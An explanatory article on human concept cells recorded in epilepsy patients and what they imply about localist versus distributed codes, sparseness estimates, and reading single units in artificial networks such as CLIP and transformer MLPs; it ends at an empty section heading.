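# Concept cells in the human brain and what they teach about reading single units in artificial networks

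## What does it mean for one unit to represent a concept?

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to varied presentations of one person, place or thing, and to few of the other stimuli that researchers test. The medial temporal lobe (MTL) consists of the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal cortex, regions that people need to form conscious memories. The best-known example of a concept cell is a neuron that fired to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to pictures of other actors (*Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). Artificial networks contain units that look similar. CLIP, an image-recognition system from OpenAI, has a neuron that fires to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man and to drawings of him. *Multimodal Neurons in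 Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of such neurons on their likeness to those in the brain.

Both findings raise the question of what one unit's selective response shows about where the brain, or the network, represents the concept. Neuroscientists disagree partly about how many neurons represent each concept. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* describes the options as a few thousand neurons or fewer, or hundreds of millions spread widely through the brain. The answer has practical importance for interpretability researchers, who try to work out how artificial networks compute their outputs. If single units stand for single concepts, these researchers can read a network one unit at a time.

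### Spikes and activations

A neuron in the brain signals mainly by firing brief electrical impulses, called spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. To find out whether a neuron responds to a picture, researchers count the spikes in a short window after the picture appears and compare the count with the neuron's usual rate. That rate is low, so even a short burst stands out. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 hippocampal concept cells averaged 2.28 spikes a second while the patients were awake. An electrode picks up spikes from several neurons at once, so software sorts them by shape into "units", each of which may be one neuron or several. Niediek and colleagues classed 756 of the 1,415 units they followed as single neurons and 659 as mixtures.

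An artificial neuron has an activation instead of spikes. The activation is a number that the network computes afresh for every input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which three neurons in one layer have activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer multiplies them by its own weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a total of about −3 from the same inputs, but its activation is zero because any negative total is set to zero. In many image networks, "neuron" refers to a channel, which applies one small filter across the whole image and produces a map of activations. The word "unit" covers both single neurons and channels.

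Most language models are transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to this list, which is called the residual stream. Each layer has a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, with thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors. One vector detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the result is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies the other vector by that activation and adds the product to the stream. This second vector is fixed, and only the amount added varies from input to input. A researcher can therefore study what activates an MLP neuron separately from how its output affects the rest of the model. A log of activations covers only the inputs that activate the neuron.

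### Selectivity, invariance and sparseness

A unit is more selective the fewer of the tested stimuli or concepts it responds to. It is invariant if it responds similarly to different presentations of the same thing, such as a portrait, a cartoon and a written name. Sparseness is the fraction of stimuli to which a unit responds above a set threshold, and a smaller fraction means a sparser code. The size of the test affects selectivity and sparseness differently because selectivity is a count and sparseness is a proportion.

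A unit can be selective, invariant or sparse without having the other two properties. One unit, tested on only three stimuli, might fire to a photograph of a woman called Anna but not to her written name or to a photograph of her brother Boris. It is selective because it responds to one person of two, but it is not invariant because it does not respond to Anna's name, and one response in three stimuli is not sparse. A second unit might fire to every photograph of every face, in a test that consists mostly of faces. It is invariant because it responds to Anna in the same way from all angles, but it is not selective because it responds to everyone else too, and it is not sparse because it is active most of the time. A third unit might fire to 40 out of 10,000 photographs, each of a different and unrelated thing, and stay silent when the same 40 things appear from another side. Its responses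 are very sparse, at 0.4 percent, but neither invariant nor selective for anything in particular.

Selectivity and invariance also separate in real recordings. Niediek and colleagues found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures they tested. They reserve the term "concept cell" for the 86 of these that also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, likewise require both selectivity and invariance. In the visual cortex of monkeys, the two can even trade off. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* describes one neuron that responded to few objects and was sensitive to changes in their size, position and orientation, and another that responded to many objects and tolerated such changes. A response to one picture out of a hundred is therefore poor evidence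 that the neuron would respond to a second picture of the same thing.

Some authors use "sparseness" for the fraction of a population's units that a single stimulus activates. *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* (Földiák, 2002) calls this the activity ratio, and the separate name is worth keeping. For units that are either on or off, the average activity ratio equals the average sparseness of the units, because both equal the fraction of unit-stimulus pairs in which the unit is on. But the activity ratio for one stimulus can differ greatly from the sparseness of one unit. If every unit fired only to the same picture, each would look extremely selective, yet that picture would activate the entire population. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) uses such perfectly correlated units to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse population.

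### Four concepts on six units

A localist code dedicates each unit to one entity, as a keyboard gives each letter its own key. A distributed code represents each entity as a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in several patterns. Földiák's example is ASCII, which stores letters as strings of ones and zeros. It is dense because about half the digits are ones for an average letter. Distributed codes can also be sparse, with a small share of the units on at any time.

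The table illustrates the difference with an invented example of four concepts (Anna, Boris, a castle and a harbour) and six units, each either on or off. It lists the units that are on for each concept.

| Concept | Localist code | Sparse distributed code | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Boris | 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Castle | 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Harbour | 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 5, 6 |

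The activity ratio is one sixth in the localist code, one third in the sparse code and one half in the dense code. Units 5 and 6 are unused in the localist and sparse codes until someone adds more concepts. In the localist code, they could also duplicate the units for Anna and Boris.

Six units can represent at most six concepts if each unit is dedicated to one concept, but 15 if each concept is assigned a pair of units, 20 if each is assigned a set of three, and 64 if any on-off pattern can stand for a concept. In general, N on-off units can represent N things in a localist code and up to 2^N in a dense one. Foldiak and Endres count this low capacity among the main drawbacks of localist codes, but they weigh it against the ease of learning. Strengthening a single connection from the Anna unit can attach a new fact to Anna with no risk of attaching it to Boris. They regard sparse distributed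 codes as a good compromise.

An observer records unit 1 and tests two concepts, Anna and the castle. In all three codes (localist, sparse and dense), unit 1 fires to Anna and not to the castle. The observer concludes each time that unit 1 is the Anna unit, but is right only about the localist code. In the sparse code unit 1 also fires to the harbour, and in the dense code it also fires to Boris.

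With six units and six possible pairs of concepts, there are 36 such experiments for each code, and counting their results shows that this one was not an unlucky choice.

| The recorded unit fires to | Localist code | Sparse distributed code | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of the two concepts | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| both concepts | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| neither concept | 24 | 16 | 6 |

The result that looks most like a dedicated unit appears twice as often in the dense code as in the localist one because units in the dense code fire more. Testing all four concepts on unit 1 would distinguish the localist code, where it responds to one concept, from the sparse and dense codes, where it responds to two. To tell the sparse code from the dense one, the observer must record other units and count those that never fire. Silent units are hard to interpret in the brain. Niediek and colleagues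 note that any of theirs might have turned out to be a concept cell if the right concept had been tested.

Real units are also harder to classify because their responses come in degrees. The psychologists Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, discuss a model of reading that has one unit for each word. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur", but it also partly activates the unit for "blue". A unit in a localist code can therefore respond weakly to a second thing. Plaut and McClelland add that a code is localist or distributed only relative to some set of entities. The same model has a layer with one unit per letter in each position, which is localist for letters and distributed for words. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, place the rival schemes on a single continuum, where measuring sparseness is more useful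 than applying a label.

If Anna has no connection with the harbour, unit 1 in the sparse code is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports that many neurons represent unrelated features, and discusses the superposition hypothesis, which would explain this. Under superposition, a network layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of activity across several neurons, and the directions overlap. A concept may therefore be present without having its own unit. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they searched for a "San Francisco" neuron and found none.

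### Four claims about one unit

When someone says that a unit "represents" a concept X, the word can carry any of four claims:

1. The unit responds to X.
2. The unit responds only to X.
3. The system uses the unit for X.
4. The system's knowledge of X lies in that unit.

Recordings can establish that a unit responds to X. Researchers present X several times and compare the unit's responses with its responses to other stimuli. To test whether it responds to the concept rather than to one picture, they present X in different forms.

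Exclusiveness is much harder to show. Plaut and McClelland point out that proving it would require testing the neuron on all possible things, so researchers can only estimate how sparse its responses are within their sample. A cell can also pass the usual tests for a concept cell without being exclusive. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a neuron that fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also fired to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three men acted in the *Rocky* films.

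Recordings alone can't establish whether the system uses the unit, because that depends on the unit's effects. The direct test is ablation, which means removing or changing a unit's activity to see what the system then fails to do. For each of 200 well-known people and places, Yona and colleagues picked the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and steadily to prompts about it, then multiplied that neuron's activation by a negative number. In 131 cases, the language model lost much of its recall of the matching entity but otherwise kept working. The other 69 neurons did not pass this test, although they had been selected in the same way.

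Conversely, units with no obvious preference may carry useful information. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* describes a computer model that used the firing of ten patients' neurons to decode what they were recalling. Of 626 units, 37 responded selectively to a single character in a video the patients had seen. Decoding was no better for concepts with more of these selective units. This result shows that counting selective units is a poor way to measure how much information a recording holds. It does not show how the patients remembered, because a decoder can use signals that the brain ignores.

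The strongest claim is that knowledge of a concept is located in the unit itself, and the most famous story in this field depends on it. In a 1969 lecture, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin described a fictional surgeon who deletes the cell that codes for a patient's mother, and with it every memory of her, and then goes looking for "grandmother cells". The story requires the cell to hold that knowledge, which is more than the brain merely using the cell. Plaut and McClelland contrast this with the retina, which people need in order to recognise a seen object and which contains all the relevant visual information, but which cannot recognise anything by itself. On their account, knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units, and a pattern of activity is only what those connections produce for a given input. In their reading model, however, the knowledge that "time" is a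 word exists only in the connections between one word unit and its letters, so deleting that unit removes the word from the model's vocabulary.

In the invented example, deleting unit 1 also distinguishes the localist code from the other two, which recording unit 1's responses to two concepts could not do. Without unit 1, the localist code has no pattern for Anna, but the other three concepts are unaffected. In the sparse code, Anna still has unit 2 and the harbour still has unit 4. Both the sparse and dense codes keep four distinct patterns. But if unit 5 in the localist code were a copy of unit 1, that code would also still represent Anna after the deletion, so an ablation that does no damage does not prove that a code is distributed.

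## What did recordings from epilepsy patients find?

What researchers know about concept cells comes from people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors needed to place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for medical reasons. Researchers can't put electrodes into a healthy brain just for research, or delete a person's neurons to see what that person forgets.

### Electrodes for surgery, wires for research

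Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014). Surgeons can help some of these patients by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but they have to find it first. If scalp recordings and brain scans leave the location in doubt, surgeons implant electrodes inside the skull and wait for seizures, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Electrodes on the brain's surface don't reach the MTL well, so surgeons often use depth electrodes there, which are flexible probes with metal contacts.

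The contacts record the combined activity of many cells. To record single neurons as well, researchers thread a bundle of micro-wires, each 40 micrometres wide, through the hollow probe so that they stick out 3 to 5 millimetres beyond its tip. In a typical bundle, eight wires record and a ninth serves as a reference. The patients are awake while they wait for seizures, and they can follow instructions and say what they recognise.

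Doctors alone decide where the electrodes go, on medical grounds, so researchers can record only from neurons that happen to lie near the wires. The recordings also come from brains with epilepsy, though Rey and colleagues note that usually only a few of the implanted sites turn out to contribute to the seizures.

Software first picks out a micro-wire's spikes from the noise of more distant neurons by filtering the signal and marking each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold based on the noise level. It then sorts the spikes into clusters by shape. A cluster counts as a single unit if its spikes look alike, stand out from the noise and almost never follow each other within 3 milliseconds, since a neuron needs a short time to recover between spikes. A cluster that fails these checks is a mixture, called a multi-unit.

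In one of Rey and colleagues' recordings, sorting the spikes revealed a response to a picture of the Taj Mahal that nobody could have seen in the unsorted data. A single wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and the software split them into five clusters. One cluster held only 1 percent of the spikes, and about a fifth of those came around the times when the picture was on the screen.

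Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000), in *Category-specific visual responses of single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, recorded 427 neurons and found that 14 percent responded selectively to categories such as faces, houses, famous people or animals. These cells were the precursors of concept cells, but a neuron that prefers animals is far less selective than one that fires to a single actress. Quian Quiroga's supplement to the 2005 study, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, explains why the earlier work rarely found more selective cells. Researchers used to set the voltage thresholds at the start of an experiment, when very selective neurons were silent, so they usually missed these neurons. By 2005 the team could store the continuous signal, sort it afterwards with better software, and record from 64 channels instead of 16.

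### The 2005 experiment

In earlier recordings, the team had found one unit that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton and another that responded only to pictures of the Beatles. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported a systematic search for such units in eight patients.

The search had two stages. In a screening session, a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, in shuffled order. To keep the patient's attention, the researchers asked for a key press after each picture to indicate whether it contained a face. They then quickly identified every picture that had drawn a response from at least one unit. In a testing session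 soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different views of each of those people or things, along with single pictures of others. If too few pictures had drawn a response, they added those that had come closest to doing so. An average testing session had about 89 pictures, with multiple views of 14 individuals or objects. All the results below come from 21 testing sessions.

The researchers counted a unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over its six showings, so that one or two chance bursts could not count as a response. The unit was considered responsive to the picture if this median was at least two spikes and exceeded the unit's mean baseline count by more than 5 standard deviations. A strict threshold makes sense because 993 units and 89 pictures give roughly 88,000 chances for a false alarm. The two-spike minimum matters most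 for nearly silent units. For the Jennifer Aniston unit, 5 standard deviations above baseline was only 0.82 spikes, so without the minimum, a median of one spike would have been enough.

Of the 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units), 132 responded to at least one picture. Fifty-one of these passed a further test for invariance: 38 for a particular person, six for a landmark, five for an animal and two for a food. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The researchers also showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight responsive units fired selectively to a person or object and to its written name.

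| Region | Responsive units | Invariant units | Units that also responded to the written name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 60 | 27 | 6 |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Amygdala | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| All four | 132 | 51 | 8 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the recorded units were concept cells in the full sense, responding to a concept's name as well as to varied pictures of it.

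### How the invariance test works

The Aniston unit lay in the left posterior hippocampus. In that session the patient saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed Aniston alone. The unit rarely fired before pictures appeared, averaging 0.02 spikes in 700 milliseconds, but it responded to pictures of Aniston with an average of nearly five spikes in a 300-millisecond window.

To measure invariance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to describe how well a signal separates two groups. Suppose an observer sees only the spike count for each picture and guesses "Aniston" whenever the count exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the seven Aniston pictures with counts above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other 80 with counts above it. Both rates are zero when the threshold is very high, and more pictures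 exceed it as it is lowered. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold.

The area under this curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen Aniston picture drew more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counting as half. A unit with no preference has an area of about 0.5. For the Aniston unit, all seven Aniston pictures drew more spikes than any of the other 80, so the area was 1.00.

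The researchers then checked how easily a unit could get a high area by chance. They drew 99 random sets of seven pictures and computed the area for each. A unit counted as invariant only if its real area was larger than all 99, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred times. This comparison also guards against counting a unit that responds to just one photograph. If a unit fired to one of the seven Aniston pictures and to no other picture, its area would be 0.57. About eight of the 99 random sets would be expected to include that photograph and would have the same area, so the unit would almost certainly fail.

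A unit could pass and still respond to more than one thing. Areas for the 51 invariant units ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. One unit with an area of 0.78 responded to pictures of the basketball player Kobe Bryant but also to other images. It came from the same micro-wire as the Aniston unit. Quian Quiroga points out that poor sorting would have merged the two into one multi-unit that appeared to respond to both Aniston and Bryant.

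The result also depends on how the researchers grouped the pictures. The unit did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which the researchers counted among the 80 other pictures. Had they counted these as pictures of Aniston, the area would have been below 1.00. A multi-unit on the other side of the same patient's brain responded to the couple but not to Aniston alone. "Aniston unit" is therefore a convenient but slightly inexact label, because the unit did not respond to every picture that included her.

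### Costumes, a mistaken landmark and names

A unit in another patient's right anterior hippocampus gives better evidence that the response depends on who the person is. It fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played. It did not fire to images of Catwoman that didn't show Berry, so the costume is unlikely to be the cause. It also fired to the written words "Halle Berry". The area under its curve was 0.99. A written name and a photograph share no obvious visual feature, so a detector for some detail of Berry's face could not produce this pattern alone.

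In another case the response matched a patient's mistake. A multi-unit in the left anterior hippocampus fired to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated them as one landmark in the ROC test, which gave an area under the curve of 0.97. The unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower".

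Because this was a multi-unit, one neuron might have responded to the Opera House and a neighbouring neuron to the temple. The supplement describes a single unit in the right anterior hippocampus that responded to both buildings, which makes that explanation less likely in general. Visual resemblance is harder to exclude. It could explain why the patient confused the buildings and why a neuron responded to both, but not why it responded to the written name.

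In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), Quian Quiroga, Kraskov, Koch and Fried added computer-spoken names to the stimuli. Patients received five stimuli for each person or object: three pictures, the written name and the spoken name. The team recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients, according to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*. Cohanpour and Hopkins (2013) write in class slides about the study that 79 neurons responded significantly to at least one stimulus.

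One neuron in the left anterior hippocampus responded to all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the session. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the original descriptions of both neurons. Cohanpour and Hopkins mention a third unit, in a football fan, that responded to several pictures of Diego Maradona, including one that the patient could recognise from clues such as the shirt.

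The neuron's response to spoken names strengthens the case that it isn't responding to visual features, since a sound has none. But the response to the name may be indirect. A patient who hears "Oprah Winfrey" may picture her face, and earlier experiments that Rey and colleagues review found that imagining a picture can activate the same neurons as seeing it. Either way, the response depends on what the patient has learned about Winfrey, because nothing in the sound connects it to her face.

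The 2009 study also found that responses across pictures, text and sound became more common along the pathway through the MTL. Cohanpour and Hopkins place the peak in the hippocampus. The 2005 counts fit this pattern. The parahippocampal cortex, which is earlier on the pathway, had the largest share of units that were invariant across pictures but none that responded to a name, although 20 responsive units are too few to confirm the pattern.

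Some of these responses must have formed within a day or two. Five neurons fired to one or more of the researchers running the experiments, including one that fired to Quian Quiroga. The patients had never met these researchers before the study.

### How screening shapes the results

A testing session mostly uses people and things that already drew responses during screening, so its results cannot show how often MTL neurons respond to things picked at random. The screening pictures were also a sample that favoured responses. Quanta Magazine recounts that Quian Quiroga first tried photographs of Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman, but had to switch to more familiar faces because the patients didn't know who they were. Rey and colleagues review later work which found that neurons respond most often to pictures of the patients' relatives, the patients themselves and the researchers, less often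 to celebrities, and least often to strangers.

Despite this selection, 861 of the 993 units in the 2005 study did not respond to anything shown in the testing sessions. Some of them may still have been concept cells for people who were not included.

Screening is less of a problem for the finding of invariance. The researchers knew in advance that one picture of Aniston had produced a response, but they did not know whether the same unit would respond to other photographs. They also measured every response again in the testing session. Repeated showings suggest that such responses last. Rey and colleagues found that a unit that had responded to the Taj Mahal responded again five hours later. When they showed pictures up to 35 times, responses weakened at first but levelled off above baseline after about 15 showings. Rey and Gori later repeated the five-stimulus design with 30 showings of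 each stimulus, enough to compare how strongly a neuron responds to different pictures of one person.

The famous examples are exceptional even among units that responded. Of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 study, 81 did not pass the invariance test. On average, a responsive unit responded above threshold to 2.8 percent of the pictures in a testing session. That is two or three pictures out of 89, fewer than the number of views the patient usually saw of a single person. Many units must therefore have responded clearly to some views of a person and not to others. The ROC test can still class such a unit as invariant if the remaining views evoke slightly more spikes than most other pictures.

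The search is also more likely to find neurons that respond to more things. If a neuron responds to one in every 100 things a patient knows, and researchers show the patient 100 of those things at random, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that activates it. For a neuron that responds to one in 10,000, the chance is 1 percent. This bias is one reason why sparseness can't be estimated from a count of responses alone.

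### Why the authors did not claim one cell per person

Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the medial temporal lobe has a sparse and invariant code, in which an observer might need only a very small number of neurons to tell that a particular person is present. They gave three reasons for not making the stronger claim that single neurons code uniquely for single things.

Eight units responded to more than one individual or object. This is direct evidence that a single neuron can do so, but six of the eight were multi-units, which might have contained two neurons with different preferences. The supplement includes one convincing single unit. The unit that fired to the Opera House and the temple also fired to pictures of Aniston with Pitt.

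The sessions were also short, and in half an hour the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of the things a neuron might respond to.

Their remaining reason was how easily they had found pictures that made neurons respond. Suppose that a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and that each neuron responds to exactly one of them, with the neurons divided evenly among them. An average session recorded 47 units, so showing the patient 94 pictures would turn up about one responsive unit in every two sessions. The testing sessions averaged about six responsive units each. The simplest explanation is that each neuron responds to many things, most of which the researchers never showed.

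This argument is weaker if neurons are not divided evenly among concepts. The researchers chose pictures to suit each patient, and familiar people seem to activate more neurons than strangers do. If many neurons were dedicated to each of a patient's favourite actors, the researchers could find some of them in a short search, even if each neuron responded only to one actor.

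## How many concepts does one cell respond to, and how many cells respond to one concept?

The 2005 recordings suggested that each cell responds to many things but did not show how many. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated the number in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), using 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients.

Estimating sparseness, the fraction of things a cell responds to, helps answer both questions. If cells respond to 1 percent of things on average, and a patient knows 20,000 things, then an average cell responds to about 200 of them. Each thing also activates about 1 percent of the cells on average, because average sparseness equals the average activity ratio, which is the fraction of cells that a thing activates.

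### From responses to sparseness

Waydo and colleagues treated every unit as either responding to a picture or not. They used the same criterion for a response as the 2005 study. They assumed that different pictures and different units gave independent results, and that all units had the same sparseness, a. If a unit sees S pictures, the probability that it responds to exactly s of them is then

C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

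where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S.

This formula gives the probability of the responses for a known sparseness. The researchers used Bayes' rule to get the reverse, the probability of each sparseness given the responses. For each possible value of a, they multiplied the formula by the value's prior probability, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. They gave all values between 0 and 1 the same prior probability. For a single unit, the result is a curve that peaks at s/S and has a mean of (s + 1)/(S + 2).

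A unit that responds to one picture in 100 has a most likely sparseness of 1 percent and a mean estimate of about 2 percent. A unit that responds to none still has a mean estimate of about 1 percent. A unit with a sparseness of 1 percent often responds to none of 100 pictures, so the lack of a response is weak evidence of a lower sparseness.

Many unresponsive units are much stronger evidence than one. If 42 units all had a sparseness of 1 percent, the chance that none would respond to any of 88 pictures would be practically zero. Waydo and colleagues therefore calculated one curve for each session, using the number of units that responded and the number of pictures that activated at least one unit. If each of N units has sparseness a, a picture activates at least one with probability 1 − (1 − a)^N.

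The average of the 34 curves peaks at 0.23 percent and has a mean of 0.54 percent, with a long tail towards higher values. Waydo and colleagues concluded that sparseness most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. But when they lowered the threshold for a response from 5 standard deviations above baseline to 3, the mean rose to 1.2 percent.

### Millions of cells and dozens of concepts

Waydo and colleagues converted these percentages into numbers of cells and concepts by assuming that the MTL has about a billion neurons across both sides of the brain and that a typical adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. The table applies these assumptions to their three main estimates.

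| Estimate of sparseness | Neurons active per stimulus | Concepts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (peak) | 2.3 million | 23 to 69 |
| 0.54% (mean) | 5.4 million | 54 to 162 |
| 1.2% (mean with the lower threshold) | 12 million | 120 to 360 |

The figures most often quoted are 50 to 150 concepts per cell and about 2 million active neurons. Plaut and McClelland cite them together, but they come from different estimates. If a stimulus activates only 2 million neurons, a cell responds to about 20 to 60 of the 10,000 to 30,000 objects.

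The estimate could be too low because it assumes that every recorded cell helps represent some stimulus. Cells with a different function would never respond to pictures and would pull the average down. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

Waydo and colleagues expected larger errors in the other direction, so they regarded their result as an upper bound. They showed patients familiar faces and places, which probably activate more cells than unfamiliar ones. The recordings also miss any neuron that fires no spikes during a session, and such neurons may be very common.

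### Too many hits for one concept per cell

As in the 2005 study, far more units responded than we would expect under a strict one-concept code. An average session in the 2006 data had 42 units and 88 pictures. If the cells were divided evenly among 20,000 things, about 0.185 units (42 × 88 / 20,000) would respond per session. The actual average was 7.9, about 43 times as many. Thorpe makes the same objection in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, writing that the hit rate for such cells "seems too high".

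If each cell responded to only one concept, there would have to be only about 470 concepts for a session to yield 7.9 responsive units. There are two ways to defend a number that small.

One defence, which also applies to the 2005 data, is that familiar things have far more cells than others. For this to work, each thing in the pictures would need 43 times the average number of cells. About 470 such things would then take up all the cells, leaving none for the other 19,500.

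Waydo and colleagues suggest that the cells might instead signal that a stimulus is recent or familiar, as part of a memory system that keeps track of perhaps a few hundred items at a time. A cell could then respond to only one or a few of the items in current use, which would explain the hit rate if the pictures in the experiment were among those items. Millions of cells would still respond to each picture, so only the estimate of concepts per cell would change.

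The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who defends localist codes, proposed in 2009 that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all represent the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that this misreads the calculation. Waydo and colleagues defined sparseness as a share of distinct stimuli, so a cell for one person would have a sparseness of 1 divided by the number of distinct stimuli. If that sparseness is at least 0.2 percent, there can be at most 1/0.002 = 500 distinct stimuli, which Plaut and McClelland consider far too few.

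The figure of 50 to 150 does come from multiplying sparseness by a count of different objects, so extra photographs of one person can't add to it. However, the limit of 500 assumes that all cells have the same sparseness. If most cells are much sparser than the average, the limit for those cells is much higher.

### Why one sparseness does not fit

The 2006 data already suggested that cells differ in how many pictures they respond to. With a sparseness of 0.54 percent, the model predicts that 17.9 pictures per session will activate at least one unit, close to the observed 16.4, but it also predicts 15.9 responsive units, twice the observed 7.9. With a sparseness of 0.23 percent, it predicts 7.7 responsive units, close to the observed number, but only 8.1 pictures that activate a unit. Collins and Jin conclude in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that a single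 sparseness figure is a compromise between two very different kinds of cell, a few that respond to several pictures each and many that respond to almost none.

A weakness of their own fit is that they took 51 to be the number of units that responded to exactly one picture during screening. In the 2005 study, 51 was the number of units that passed the invariance test in the later testing sessions.

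Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, avoided this problem by using a full set of counts that Mormann and colleagues published in 2008. The hippocampal data cover 1,194 units, and the patients saw about 97 pictures per session. Magyar and Collins first fitted a model in which every unit responds to the same fraction of stimuli, and got 0.26 percent. They then fitted a model with two populations, in which about 7 percent of the units respond to 2.6 percent of stimuli and the other 93 percent respond to only 0.1 percent. (The abstract gives 7 percent, but the results table gives 6 percent, plus or minus 1.) The next table compares the real counts with those predicted by each fit.

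| Pictures a unit responded to | Units observed | Expected with one population | Expected with two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 21 |

The one-population model predicts twice as many units with a single response as were observed, and almost none with four or more. Raising the sparseness would produce more units with several responses but leave too few unresponsive ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. Magyar and Collins measured the mismatch with a chi-squared statistic, which should be in the low single digits for a good fit. It was about 510 for the one-population model and 2.3 for the two-population model.

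They also tried a model with both active cells and cells that never respond. It fitted far better than the one-population model, with a chi-squared of 20, but it predicted too few units with exactly one response. Explaining the data therefore requires a large group of cells that respond very rarely, in addition to a small group that respond more often.

The two-population model also fits the entorhinal cortex well, but it fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly. The exact values are uncertain even in the hippocampus, because an average session had too few pictures to distinguish a sparseness of 0.1 percent from a mixture such as 0.05 and 0.2 percent. The 0.1 percent is an average over the sparser group.

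Magyar and Collins suggest that a cell's sparseness may depend on the subject matter, so the two populations need not be two anatomical types of cell. A cell that almost never responds to famous people might respond more often to musical tunes, and another cell might do the reverse.

### Which cells do researchers see?

A small group of active cells can account for much of what researchers see. Suppose researchers recorded 1,000 hippocampal cells with the fitted values and showed 100 pictures of different things. Seventy of the cells would have a sparseness of 2.6 percent and a 93 percent chance each of responding to at least one picture, so about 65 would respond. The other 930 would each have a 9.5 percent chance, so about 89 would respond. About 42 percent of the 154 responding cells would therefore come from a group that makes up 7 percent of the population.

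| | 70 cells with a sparseness of 2.6% | 930 cells with a sparseness of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 5 | 841 |
| Exactly one response | 13 | 84 |
| Two or more responses | 52 | 4 |

(The second column of cell counts adds up to 929 because of rounding.)

A cell that responds to several different pictures almost certainly belongs to the small group. A cell that responds to exactly one picture looks dedicated to it, and in about six cases out of seven it belongs to the ultra-sparse group. But even an ultra-sparse cell would respond to about 20 of the 20,000 things the patient knows. If it responds to one picture in a session of 100, the other 19 or so things would almost always be among the 19,900 the researchers did not show.

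A cell from the small group would respond to about 520 of the 20,000 things. The average over all 1,000 cells is about 55, close to the older estimate, but few cells are near that average. Together the 1,000 cells give about 275 responses to 100 pictures, and the 70 cells in the small, less selective group produce two thirds of these. If the whole MTL were like this, a typical picture would activate about 2.75 million neurons, most of them from the less selective group.

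### Neurons that never fire

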